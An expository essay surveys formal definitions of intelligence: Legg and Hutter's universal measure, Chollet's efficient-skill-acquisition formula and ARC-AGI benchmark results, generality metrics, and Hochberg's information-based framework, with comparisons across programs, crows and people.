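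$K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on a chosen computer, called the "reference machine". A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, whereas a long random string usually can't be produced by a program much shorter than itself. Each additional bit of complexity halves an environment's weight in the sum.

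These weights are a version of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. After 2, 4, 6, 8, most people expect 10. The formula $2k^4-20k^3+70k^2-98k+48$ fits the same four numbers but gives 58 next. Legg and Hutter think an intelligent agent should expect 10, and giving simple environments more weight means that agents which prefer simple patterns score higher on average.

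Noticing a pattern does not always help. In another of their examples, a man points to a series of $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" Each "yes" wins the player the note, until the thirteenth "yes" gets the player shot. A dim player who never noticed the pattern might say "no" and survive. Summing performance over many environments keeps this kind of luck from counting as intelligence.

AIXI, an agent Hutter had defined earlier, has the highest possible score. It considers every computable environment that fits what it has observed, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI or calculate $K$ exactly, so the formula defines intelligence without providing a test of it.

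### Changing the reference machine

If there were only two environments, with shortest programs of 2 and 3 bits, their weights would be 1/4 and 1/8. On another reference machine, the first environment might need 3 bits and the second 2, which would swap the weights.

| Agent | Reward in environment 1 | Reward in environment 2 | Score with weights 1/4 and 1/8 | Score with weights 1/8 and 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
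| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.1625 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.2125 | 0.275 |

Agent A is more intelligent on the first machine and agent B on the second, although neither agent has changed.

The choice of universal machine can greatly change the weight $2^{-K}$, though it hardly matters for many other uses of Kolmogorov complexity. Any universal machine can run another's programs through an interpreter, so switching machines adds at most the interpreter's length to $K$. But each extra bit halves the weight, so ten extra bits reduce it about a thousandfold.

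Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how much the choice of reference machine can distort an agent's score. They imagine an environment in which one choice of first action brings a reward of 1 forever and the other brings 0 forever. They construct a reference machine that gives this environment 99.9% of the total weight. An agent that happens to start with the right action scores above 0.999, and every other agent scores below 0.001. AIXI, supposedly the most intelligent agent, was designed for the original machine. If it starts with the wrong action, it scores near the bottom.

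They also prove that for any computable behaviour, including doing nothing, some machine gives it almost the highest possible score. They conclude that the measure, which Hutter helped to invent, is "entirely subjective".

Nobody has found a satisfactory definition of "natural" that could be used to exclude rigged machines. Requiring machines to have short interpreters for each other doesn't solve the problem, because the rigged machine needs only about ten extra bits to run any ordinary environment. Measuring the length of an interpreter also requires a reference machine.

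The best reply is that these machines are contrived. Legg and Hutter expected the choice among simple machines to make little difference to highly capable agents, which can adapt to many environments. The theorems show that a bad machine can ruin the ranking, but they don't show that the machines people would choose do so.

### Approximating the measure

In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) tried one such machine. They generated random programs in BF, a programming language with eight commands, and used each program as an environment. A random generator produces longer programs less often, so a plain average over the sample already gives them less weight. They discarded programs that took too long to respond. They ran the others twice, once with the rewards reversed, so that random behaviour would score zero.

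They tested most agents on 10,000 sampled programs. In runs of 100,000 rounds, the agents ranked in the expected order. An agent that only tracked the average reward for each action beat random behaviour. Three versions of Q-learning, which also learns how the value of an action depends on the situation, did better. MC-AIXI, a rough approximation of AIXI that a computer can run, came first, but it learned slowly and lost this advantage in shorter runs. Changing the number of symbols and other details of the machine had little effect on the results, which is encouraging, although all the variants were versions of one language.

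*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that environments with a complexity of 100 or less determine the score almost completely, although almost all environments are more complex. Some concentration is unavoidable, because a finite total weight spread over infinitely many environments must fall mostly on a finite number of them. Environments within that limit are also not necessarily trivial. A hundred bits is about 30 symbols in the version of BF that Legg and Veness used, and they could not make sense of many of the environments whose programs were that long.

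Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, uses a language model as the reference machine. The test asks an AI system to continue a sequence. Its measure of difficulty is

$$Kt=\min_p\left\{c(p)+\log_2\tau(p)\right\}$$

where $p$ is a hint that enables the reference model to continue the sequence, $c(p)$ is the hint's cost in bits and $\tau(p)$ is the number of tokens (pieces of text) that the model processes. A hint costs little if the model finds its words likely after seeing the sequence. A 30-bit hint that leads to an answer in 1,024 tokens gives a difficulty of 40 bits. The test excludes ambiguous sequences such as *a, b, b, c, c*, where the next letter could be *c* (three *c*s after two *b*s) or *d* (every letter after *a* comes twice).

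With a small model, Qwen3-14B, as the reference machine, 51 of 151 sequences passed all the checks. Their difficulty correlated at −0.79 with the success of twelve other models, so difficulty measured with a weak model predicted fairly well how difficult the sequences were for much stronger ones.

Changing the reference machine had a modest effect on the ranking. With Qwen3-14B as the reference machine, the estimated success rate fell to one third at 171 bits for Gemini 3.8 Flash and at 165 bits for Claude Fable 5.1. With Phi-4, another small model, the figures were 162 and 174, which reversed the order of the two models, as in the example of agents A and B. This reversal may be due to chance, because the two sets of sequences differed. GPT-5.6 Sol came first with both reference machines, and the same two small models came last. Legg and Hutter predicted roughly this, although two language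 models trained on human text are more alike than two arbitrary computers.

Continuing a sequence does not involve acting. Legg and Veness criticized an earlier test of this type for leaving out exploration, where an agent has to try things to learn what they do. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) takes a third approach, replacing the infinite sum with a weighted sum over a finite list of tasks. This sum is computable, but someone has to choose the tasks and weights, which the original formula was supposed to avoid.

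### Programs, people and crows

Legg and Hutter rank IBM's chess computer Deep Blue below a very simple learner. The learner keeps a table of which action has worked best after each observation, and usually repeats that action. Deep Blue is superb at chess, but chess has only a small weight in their measure, and Deep Blue can't exploit even the simplest pattern in any other environment.

Adding abilities to the simple learner raises its score. If it remembers the last two rounds, it can discover that alternating between two actions brings more reward. If it also looks two rounds ahead, it can learn to climb a playground slide for the reward of sliding down. Generic abilities such as memory and planning therefore raise the score only through environments where they bring more reward.

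A trained language model is harder to compare with AIXI. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, point out that AIXI is a learning algorithm, so its proper counterpart is a language model's design together with its training method. Comparing AIXI with a trained model would require first giving AIXI the same training data. Legg and Hutter both co-wrote the paper.

Legg and Hutter suspected that people might not score especially well on a universal measure of intelligence, because much of the human brain is specialised for human senses. In experiments that Legg and Veness describe, people did no better than a simple Q-learning program. The environments had three, six or nine states with random links between them, and Legg and Veness think such patterns suit algorithms better than people. That is plausible, but a universal measure may include many such environments. If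 it ranked Q-learning level with people, it would be measuring something far from what "intelligence" ordinarily means.

Human tests can mislead in the same way. *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011) describes simple programs, written by Sanghi and Dowe in 2003, that scored about as well as people on IQ tests.

To test a crow, an experimenter would have to turn the symbols into something the crow can use, perhaps lights for observations, keys to peck for actions and grain for rewards. The score would then depend partly on the apparatus and partly on appetite, since a full crow may stop working for grain. This is Macphail's problem of contextual variables again, and the formula does not solve it.

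The formula also treats reward as something the environment supplies, which is natural for a game but odd for an animal. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that the pain of touching something hot comes from inside the person, but an agent that controlled its own rewards could give itself the maximum. They say a more accurate model would have a separate goal system that judges the state of the environment and rewards the agent, but they make it part of the environment for simplicity. A tester can write a goal system for a program, but can only guess how a crow's existing goal system values grain. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) avoids this difficulty by measuring the computational capacity that makes achieving goals possible, without specifying any goals. This moves the definition back towards generic ability.

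One could connect even a thermostat, which can hardly act, to these environments. Whether or not it has goals of its own, it would collect whatever rewards its few outputs happened to bring. In Legg and Veness's version, any system that ignores rewards would average exactly zero, because it would behave the same way when the rewards were reversed, and the two totals would cancel. James's iron filings would therefore score zero, as they should. So would the wall-following robot Bug1 and Deep Blue, which would keep playing to win even if the environment rewarded losing. A brilliant person who ignored the rewards would also score zero, which is awkward for the measure.

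### A table of stored answers

The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that passes the Turing test by looking up every reply in an enormous table. The machine seems to have no intelligence, yet it behaves as if it did. A lookup table would also score well on universal intelligence. Leike and Hutter prove that, for a version of the measure that discounts later rewards, an agent can get arbitrarily close to the highest score by storing enough of AIXI's early actions in a table.

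For instance, if each round's reward counts 5% less than the one before, only about 1% of the total value comes after round 90. A table that covers the first 90 rounds would therefore score within 0.01 of AIXI. Even if the environment could give only two responses each round, the table would need $2^{90}-1$ entries, or about $10^{27}$.

Legg and Hutter accept that such a machine would be intelligent. They care about how well it works, and don't mind if it is absurdly inefficient. They also refuse to give credit for using less computing power. A rat that could learn and solve problems as well as a person would not be more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller. (How much experience a system needs in order to learn is a different question, and later definitions made it central.)

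This is quite a strong defence of the measure. A table of any practical size would cover few environments and score badly, and nobody could fill in the huge table, because no general method can compute AIXI's actions. Testing a system on freshly generated environments also leaves little room for memorized answers. But anyone who still thinks the huge table would be unintelligent must believe that intelligence depends partly on how a system gets its results. Pei Wang's definition makes intelligence depend on this. The computer scientist David Dowe proposed a similar change to the Turing test, which would also require the machine to have a compressed representation of its subject and so rule out a table.

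### Manski's objection to Occam's razor

Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, approve of judging decisions across a wide range of environments but reject giving more weight to the simple ones. They consider "simplicity" a vague word and know of no serious reason to believe that simpler environments are more likely to be real. Scientists find simplicity and complexity side by side, with elementary particles making up galaxies and individual people making up firms and nations.

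The charge of vagueness has a good answer, since $K$ is exact once someone has chosen a reference machine, although that choice remains open. The other charge is harder to answer, but there is a partial reply. Only finitely many environments have programs shorter than any given length, so the weights can have a finite total only if they approach zero as complexity grows. But this doesn't require the weight to halve with each added bit, or a 10-bit environment to count for more than a 20-bit one.

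Dominitz and Manski prefer to start from decision theory, whose first step is to eliminate any option that is never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. This step needs no weights, but it cannot choose between agents A and B, because each does better in one environment. Across all computable environments, it cannot eliminate any agent, or even rank a crow above a thermostat. Leike and Hutter prove that for any two agents that behave differently, there is an environment that rewards the first and punishes the second, and another that does the reverse.

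The weights could reflect the world we live in. Legg and Veness suggested a reference machine with three-dimensional space and elementary physics built in, so that realistic environments would have short programs. Genewein and colleagues suggest restricting the tasks to those of "current and future human interest", or giving such tasks more weight. This would make the score more useful for judging AI, but also make it human-centred again. They describe their use of the original score as "not literal", and informally define superintelligence by performance on tasks that matter to humans.

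## Intelligence as efficient learning of new skills, since 2017

Universal intelligence measures how well an agent does without accounting for how much its designers built into it, and many AI tests did the same. In a 2017 survey of AI tests, Hernández-Orallo noted the paradox that researchers had become very good at building systems that do tasks for which people need intelligence, yet the systems did not seem intelligent. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, blamed the tests, arguing that they measured skill, whereas intelligence is the ability to acquire it.

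### How to buy skill

People have to learn chess, and those who can learn it can learn many other things, so skill at chess is fair evidence of a person's general ability to learn. A chess program can have the same skill without that ability. Its programmers can write in what they know about the game, or train the program on a very large number of games. Chollet describes both as ways to "buy" skill, and they work for any task the developers know about in advance. He thinks people who call such a program intelligent are mistaking the intelligence of the researchers who made it for the program's own.

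In "On the Measure of Intelligence" (2019), François Chollet defined a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skills over a range of tasks, given what it knew at the start (its priors), how much experience it had, and how far the test differed from the training. This makes intelligence a generic ability, with goals entering only through the choice of tasks.

### The formula, term by term

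Chollet separates the learner from what it produces. During training, the learner writes a "skill program", sees how the program does in various situations, and revises it. In the test, the last version faces new situations without the learner's help. For example, the learner might be the procedure that trains a neural network, and the skill program the trained network that plays one particular game. The learner's intelligence is

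$$I=\underset{T\in\text{scope}}{\text{Avg}}\left[\omega_T\,\theta_T\sum_C P_C\,\frac{GD}{P+E}\right]$$

For each task $T$, $\theta_T$ is the level of skill that counts as solving it, and $\omega_T$ is the value the tester places on solving it. $C$ is a course of training that ends in success, and $P_C$ is its probability, so a learner that succeeds half the time loses half the credit.

The other three terms are shares of a solution. Let $H(S)$ be the length in bits of the shortest program $S$ that solves the task, and $H(S\mid X)$ the length of the shortest program that produces $S$ with $X$ as a free input. These are Kolmogorov complexities, as in universal intelligence. If $L_0$ is the learner before training, its priors are

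$$P=\frac{H(S)-H(S\mid L_0)}{H(S)}$$

$P$ is the share of the solution that the learner already contains. Irrelevant knowledge hardly affects it, so a chess learner that also knows French history has almost the same $P$ as one that doesn't.

Experience is the useful information that the training data offer at each step:

$$E=\frac{1}{H(S)}\sum_t\left[H(S\mid L_t)-H(S\mid L_t,d_t)\right]$$

where $L_t$ is the learner at step $t$ and $d_t$ is the data it receives. Information counts only if it is relevant and the learner has not yet absorbed it. A fast learner that has everything it needs after ten lessons gains no further experience from the next 90, but a slow learner that needs all 100 has all of them counted.

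The last term, generalisation difficulty, is

$$GD=\frac{H(S\mid R,L_0)}{H(S)}$$

where $R$ is the shortest program that would have done perfectly in training. $GD$ is the share of the solution still missing when one has both that program and the learner's initial knowledge. In one of Chollet's examples, a learner sees that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". The simple rule "true if above zero" fits both, but the test includes −0.1, which is also "true". A program that stores both points and copies the nearer one gets this right, although it takes longer to write down. Chollet concludes that the simplest account of the past may be a poor preparation for the future, which puts him at odds with Legg and Hutter's use of Occam's razor.

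Built-in knowledge lowers the score in two ways, by raising $P$ and by reducing $GD$. A system that starts with a full solution has a $GD$ of zero and so scores zero. The wall-following robot Bug1, the chess computer Deep Blue and Block's enormous lookup table therefore have no intelligence, however well they perform. A crow that learns which colour hides food has some intelligence, and perhaps Ashby's homeostat does too, because it starts without a working setting and finds one. However, the homeostat's experience would include every failed setting, even repeated ones.

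Someone has to choose the values $\omega_T$, and Chollet thinks the choice should favour tasks that matter to people. He doubts that human intelligence is universal. People are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but when researchers asked for the longest route, they did worse than a very simple rule. If the tester placed no value on finding hidden food, a crow's memory for hidden food would add nothing to its measured intelligence. Chollet accepts this limitation and says he does not offer the "one true" definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his proposal, reasonably concludes that efficient learning is surely a sign of intelligence, but that the everyday idea probably includes more.

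### Twenty examples or two million

Consider two systems that reach 90% on the same task, one after 20 examples and the other after two million. Set $\theta$ to 0.9 and $\omega$ to 1, and assume that training always succeeds. The shortest program that reaches 90% has 1,000 bits. Both learners start with 100 of them, so $P=0.1$, and $GD$ is 0.5. If each of the 20 examples offers the fast learner 40 useful bits, it receives 800 in total and $E=0.8$. Its score is

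$$0.9\times\frac{0.5}{0.1+0.8}=0.5$$

The slow learner's score depends on why it was slow. If each of its two million examples offered 40 useful bits and it absorbed almost none of them, then $E=80{,}000$ and the score is about 0.0000056. If most examples repeated what it already knew, and the average example offered 0.01 useful bits, then $E=20$ and the score is 0.022. The fast learner is 89,000 times as intelligent in the first case and 22 times in the second. The number of examples is therefore not enough to determine the score, and nobody can calculate the useful bits exactly.

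These two learners began with equal priors. Now suppose that the fast learner is a crow, the slow one is a neural network, and only the network's last 20 examples came from the task. The rest came from pretraining, the general training a model receives before it is trained for a particular task. When the test begins, each learner has 700 of the 1,000 bits, the crow from evolution and the network from pretraining. The 20 examples make another 200 available to each. Pretraining had made 20,000 useful bits available to the network, including many repeats, and evolution had made 100,000 available to the crow's ancestors. $GD$ is 0.2 for a learner that starts with the 700 bits and 0.5 for one that starts with none. All these figures are invented.

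| How the tester counts the past | Crow's $P$ and $E$ | Network's $P$ and $E$ | Crow's score | Network's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution as a prior, pretraining as experience | 0.7 and 0.2 | 0 and 20.2 | 0.20 | 0.022 |
| Both as priors | 0.7 and 0.2 | 0.7 and 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Both as experience | 0 and 100.2 | 0 and 20.2 | 0.0045 | 0.022 |

The crow is rated nine times as intelligent as the network, equally intelligent, or a fifth as intelligent, although neither has changed. The ratings vary so much partly because $P$ can't exceed 1, while $E$ has no upper limit. A tester who reclassifies a long history as a prior therefore makes it count for much less.

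The first row is hard to defend because it counts the network's whole history but only the end result of the crow's. The second suits a comparison of the two learners as they are now, and it is closest to Chollet's formula, which counts experience from the start of training on the task. The third compares the processes that produced the two learners, which is reasonable, but we learn little from it about the individual crow.

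Even if evolved knowledge and pretraining both count as priors, they differ in what they can contain. Chollet notes that evolution encodes information in genes very slowly, and only about things that stay the same for a very long time. A crow therefore can't inherit the answer to last year's laboratory puzzle, but a model's pretraining data may contain it. Chollet also distinguishes inborn knowledge from inborn learning strategies, and thinks a tester should control only for the knowledge, because he considers the strategies to be the intelligence itself. He admits that the boundary is partly subjective. It is even harder to draw for a language model, because the same pretraining process supplies both knowledge and strategies.

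### ARC-AGI

Chollet built the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a test on which people and machines were meant to start with much the same knowledge. In the first two versions, now called ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then applies it to a new grid. The puzzles use no words and assume only "core knowledge" of objects, goal-directed agents, small numbers and simple geometry. Chollet thinks people are born with this knowledge and share most of it with other species, especially primates.

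ARC-AGI-3, a test run by the ARC Prize foundation and launched in March 2026, consists of small turn-based games without instructions. The foundation explains in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that a player has to explore, work out the goal, predict what each action will do and plan accordingly. People can solve all of the games.

Scores have risen quickly. When ARC-AGI-3 came out, the news site The Decoder described the first two versions as effectively saturated, but every leading model scored below 1% on the third. The first two versions remained hard for small systems on a tight budget. In the 2025 contest, the best entry scored 24% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at 20 cents per task, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Yi-Chia Chen won a year later with 91.25% and that three other teams passed 85%. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* lists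 the contest's limit as $50 of computing for 120 tasks, or about 42 cents each.

Results on ARC-AGI-3 up to December 4, 2026 depend heavily on how much of its earlier reasoning a model can keep between moves. In the standard setup, the model keeps only the notes it writes. A "provider adapter" also preserves the reasoning behind those notes.

| Model | Standard setup | With provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
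| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not reported |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7%, for $26,000 | 99.9%, for $19,000 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The costs are for the whole test. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level in the official setup. GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels when its reasoning was preserved and long histories were condensed. NVIDIA (2026) raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100% by adding a system that manages its tools and memory.

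The standard setup is useful for comparing companies' models on equal terms. The adapter's results are better evidence of what a model can do, because the adapter lets the model remember its reasoning from one move to the next, as people do. A low score without that memory reflects performance that falls short of competence. NVIDIA's system is harder to classify because it adds more than memory and so may count as outside help.

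ARC-AGI-3 comes close to measuring Chollet's experience term, because every action in a game yields some information about its rules. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. By that count, it learned the games more efficiently than most people, and anyone who still thinks people are the better learners has to argue from a difference in priors. ARC Prize also treats low dollar cost as a sign of intelligence, but Chollet's formula leaves out computing costs, which he lists as a separate kind of efficiency that one might add.

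The unmeasured term is $P$. In 2019 Chollet wrote that testers should not use such a test on AI systems with more built-in knowledge than the test assumes. A model pretrained on much of the internet has more, so his rule would exclude every model in the table.

Some researchers have tried to avoid pretraining. CompressARC, a system that learns each puzzle from that puzzle alone, solved 20–34% of ARC-AGI-1 and about 4% of ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small network from scratch in an hour and a half on the puzzles themselves, with the test answers hidden. It solved 7% of ARC-AGI-2. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, used no neural network. Their program searches for short rules, aided by hand-written detectors for core knowledge, and solved 13.33% of the public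 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at $0.000035 each.

Chollet's rules also don't let us call these systems more intelligent than the giant models for doing so much with so little, because he compares efficiency only between systems that reach the same level of skill. A learner that stops at 7% may have learned the easiest puzzles efficiently and have no way of learning the rest. Faisal mentions a later model that narrows the gap. It has 76 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard after training from scratch.

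### Generality without a population

A single number for learning efficiency doesn't show whether a system is good at many things or excellent at a few. The general factor $g$ doesn't show this either, because a single system has no $g$. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) proposes a measure of generality that needs only one system's results and the difficulty of each task.

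They plot $\psi(h)$, the system's success rate on tasks of difficulty $h$, and define capability as the area under the curve:

$$\Psi=\int_0^\infty\psi(h)\,dh$$

A fully general system succeeds at everything up to some difficulty and at nothing beyond it, so its curve is a single step. The more gradually or unevenly the curve falls, the greater its spread, and generality is one divided by the spread. One way to calculate the spread is as the standard deviation of the point at which success gives way to failure:

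$$S=\sqrt{2\int_0^\infty h\,\psi(h)\,dh-\Psi^2}$$

A system that solves every task up to difficulty 5 and none beyond has a capability of 5, and so does a system that solves half the tasks at every difficulty up to 10. The first has a spread of $\sqrt{25-25}=0$, which is perfect generality, and the second has a spread of $\sqrt{50-25}=5$. A third system that solved every task up to difficulty 1 and none beyond would also be perfectly general, but its capability would be only 1.

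Judging generality only by how much a system's scores vary from task to task can make the less general system look more general. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues describe two agents that both average 0.625 on six tasks, with a variance of 0.016 for the first and 0.203 for the second. Sorting the questions by difficulty and subject shows that the first agent fails about equally often at every level of difficulty and gets every question in one subject wrong, while the second does well on all the easy questions and worse on harder ones.

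They applied the measure to people, other animals and AI systems. On 25 problems that involved continuing a series of letters, one person showed more generality and less capability than a machine. In a separate benchmark of 140 experiments, people and Q-learning programs had similar capability, but the programs were more general. Psychologists have long suspected that $g$ matters less among more able people. The new measure mostly showed no such decline in generality among the more capable groups, whether human, animal or machine.

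Measured generality depends on the scale of difficulty. If a pocket calculator is tested on ten-digit multiplications and on identifying pictures of cats, a scale based on what people find hard gives it low generality, because it solves the difficult tasks and fails the easy ones. When difficulty is measured by the number of computing steps, the multiplications become the easy tasks. The curve then drops in a single step from success to failure, and the calculator is perfectly general. Comparing a crow with a language model would require a scale that makes sense for both, and neither species averages nor test scores provide one.

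### Novel goals

Gignac and Szodorai (2024), in *Defining intelligence*, focus on novelty instead of learning. They define human intelligence as a person's "maximal capacity to achieve a novel goal successfully" by perceiving and thinking. They define artificial intelligence as the same capacity in an artificial system that uses computational algorithms. To test either, they require a standardised task that is new to the person or system and has answers that can be marked objectively.

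"Maximal" refers to the best someone can do, which may differ much from what they usually do. In people, intelligence correlates at only about 0.45 with how much intellectual activity they typically engage in. For an AI model, the relevant score under this part of the definition is the one from the setup in which it does best, so GPT-6.2 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 would be 100%, not 70.3%.

Novelty separates intelligence from achievement, which is success with studied material, and from expertise, which is a high level of skill in a practised field. Gignac and Szodorai think Chollet's definition is too narrow because learning is only one of many human mental abilities, and Legg and Hutter's too loose because it doesn't require the goals to be new. In 2024 they judged that AI systems had shown artificial achievement, and perhaps expertise, but much less evidence of intelligence. They reserve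 the term "artificial general intelligence" for what different AI systems' scores have in common, a counterpart of $g$ that researchers can look for with factor analyses of models.

Gignac and Szodorai's definition is easier to apply than Chollet's formula, but "novel" can mean several things. Bug1's algorithm gets it to the target in every maze it enters, and each maze may be new to it. Bug1 has some intelligence if a new maze counts as a novel goal, but none if only a new kind of problem counts. The same uncertainty affects human tests. One of Gignac and Szodorai's examples of a properly marked item asks for the meaning of "ambiguous". Someone who knows the word is probably remembering it, which looks like achievement rather than intelligence by their own distinction.

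The two definitions also leave out the crow, which is neither human nor artificial. A third version for animals would be easy to write, but comparisons across the three kinds of system could then no longer refer to how each kind works. They could only use what the definitions have in common, which is success at novel goals.

### What is new to a model that has read the internet

Torres Montoya (2020), in *Computational principles of intelligence*, points out that a tester has to know the limits of a system's knowledge to tell whether it has gone beyond them. This is feasible when the tester supplies all the training data. A leading language model has too much training data to check by eye, and outsiders usually can't see it.

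Keeping the test secret is a partial solution. ARC Prize says systems can't memorise the hidden games in ARC-AGI-3, but a hidden game can still resemble public ones. In Vakde's view, every concept needed for the ARC-AGI-1 test already appears in the training puzzles. Chollet anticipated a related problem: developers who know a kind of task can prepare a system for it, even if the specific task is new to the system. His $GD$ therefore takes the learner's initial state into account.

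Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, shows how preparation and learning can both contribute to an agent's score. The agent tries short sequences of actions in each ARC-AGI-3 game and keeps files of confirmed rules and rejected guesses. It doesn't train its weights on the test games, so anything it learns during a game is in those files or in the text it is working with. However, one of the selected submissions used weights already trained for this kind of work. Its score of 75.56 on the public leaderboard therefore reflects both learning within the games and preparation for them, in unknown proportions.

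Records like these are better than the final score for checking whether a player has memorised a game or is learning it. A player that has memorised the game should make good moves from the start, whereas one that is learning should make informative mistakes and stop repeating them. The check isn't decisive, because a very quick learner may make almost no mistakes. Torres Montoya suggests varying features such as colours, shapes or board size, which would at least catch a system that relied on the original details.

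Another approach is to measure how far a problem lies from what the model has already learned. Hernández-Orallo's sequence test, which counts the bits in the hint a model needs, comes close to a practical version of $H(S\mid L_0)$. A longer hint would mean that the solution was further from what the model had learned. This treats novelty as a matter of degree, which seems right. But a model may need only a short hint because it has seen the answer or because it reasons well, and the number of bits alone doesn't distinguish the two.

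Unsolved problems offer the clearest evidence of novelty, since no training text can contain a proof that nobody has found. GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks, and Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis. Gignac and Szodorai's 2024 judgement is hard to maintain after these results. The proofs may well combine known methods, but so do most human proofs, and nobody had found the right combination before. Alpöge's involvement makes it harder to say how much of the credit belongs to Claude. The proofs are also weak evidence of efficiency in Chollet's sense, because the models were trained on far more mathematics than any person could read.

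## Hochberg's separation of generic abilities from goal abilities, 2023 to 2025

Legg and Hutter define intelligence by what an agent achieves, and Chollet defines it by one generic ability, efficient learning. Michael Hochberg, a biologist at the University of Montpellier, wanted a framework that included both and applied to everything from crystals to people.

Hochberg started from Claude Shannon's information theory of 1948, in which information is whatever reduces uncertainty and is measured in bits. The answer to a yes-or-no question carries one bit if both answers were equally likely, so a rat that learns which of eight equally likely boxes holds food gains three bits. Hochberg combined this with Legg and Hutter's emphasis on goals, and described intelligence as the ability to resolve uncertainty and so produce a result or reach a goal.

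### From understanding to planning

Hochberg's framework changed considerably between 2023 and 2025. *A Theory of Intelligences* (Hochberg, 2023) divided intelligence into solving, or reducing uncertainty on the way to a goal, and understanding, or grasping how the steps lead to that goal. Hochberg measured understanding by the accuracy of the result. An agent can do well on one and badly on the other. For example, a contestant in a treasure hunt may solve every riddle but arrive too late to claim the treasure, while another finds it by luck.

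In this version, Hochberg penalized slow solving by dividing the reduction in uncertainty by $T^\alpha$, where $T$ is the time taken and $\alpha$ sets the importance of speed. If $\alpha=1$, an agent that takes twice as long scores half as much, and if $\alpha=0$, time makes no difference. In his later formulas for solving, dividing by time or energy is an optional refinement.

The 2023 version of Hochberg's *A Theory of Intelligences* had no separate class of generic abilities. Its glossary defined an ability as the potential to apply instruments successfully to a task or goal, which ties every ability to a goal. Hochberg introduced the separation in the rewritten 2024 version, where he called his framework "unique" in distinguishing generic abilities from those that a system actually applies to goals. He also added a table of abilities and replaced understanding with planning, which means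 dividing a complex goal into a sequence of subgoals.

His later versions were more modest. In *Towards a Theory of Intelligences*, Hochberg (2025) used the term "indicators" for the formulas he had called equations a year earlier, and said that rigorous testable predictions were not yet possible. The version published in the journal *BioSystems* in October 2025 dropped the word "theory" from its title. In *An Information Framework of Intelligence*, Hochberg (2025) also made the "intelligence niche" central, an idea from ecology that he had mentioned only in passing in 2023.

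| Date | Main parts | Combined score |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Solving and understanding | Their product, for studying evolution, or a weighted average, for comparing performances |
| May 2024 | Solving and planning | Solving multiplied by a weighted term for planning |
| April 2025 | Solving and planning | Useful information gained, as a share of what the best route offers |
| October 2025 | Solving and planning, within an intelligence niche | Information relative to the goal's complexity, its difficulty or a reference |

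### Abilities in levels

Hochberg's table sorts abilities into three groups. The generic abilities, which he calls generic operators, include memory, error correction, reasoning, prediction and creativity. Goal instruments are the abilities a system applies to a particular goal, mainly solving and planning. Goal optimisation concerns how accurately, completely and efficiently the system reaches the goal, and in 2025 he called the members of this group "maximizers".

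The abilities have levels, and each higher level needs the mechanisms of the levels below it. For example, planning a series of subgoals is no use to an animal that can't achieve any of them. Solving needs a reference, such as a memory, and a way to correct errors. At higher levels, it also needs prediction, self-assessment and a way to choose between references. Hochberg expects these levels to have evolved in order, with resource-intensive improvements in accuracy and efficiency coming after the basic abilities.

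Each ability appears in the table at the most basic level at which he thinks it occurs, along with the types of system that have it. There are five types:

- natural physical systems
- AI
- single-celled organisms, fungi, plants and most invertebrates
- vertebrates, cephalopods such as octopuses, and some social insects and microbes
- humans

Parentheses mark the doubtful or partial cases. In the text, Hochberg describes the overall progression in four steps:

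| Step | What the system can do | Which systems |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Resolve a local uncertainty | All |
| 2 | Relate local uncertainties in a sequence | Most living things, including humans |
| 3 | Combine local uncertainties to reach goals more accurately and efficiently | Animals with higher cognition, including humans |
| 4 | General intelligence | Humans |

Hochberg also places artificial systems below living ones in complexity, though he stresses that the classes do not rank systems by quality or superiority. This order looks doubtful for models that can now finish unfamiliar games.

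Carroll derived his strata from correlations among test scores, whereas Hochberg's levels are hypotheses about evolution. Hochberg says it would be premature to claim a solid scientific basis for them. He notes that some birds and octopuses match or surpass some mammals in both generic and goal-applied abilities, so the types are only a rough guide to any one species.

### Niches and proxies

In ecology, a species' niche is the set of conditions in which it can persist. The intelligence niche is the set of environments, capacities and goals that matter to a system. Hochberg distinguishes the fundamental niche, everything the system could cope with, from the realised niche, what it actually deals with. A crow that has spent its life in an aviary may be able to handle many problems it never meets. Learning and evolution can enlarge the fundamental niche.

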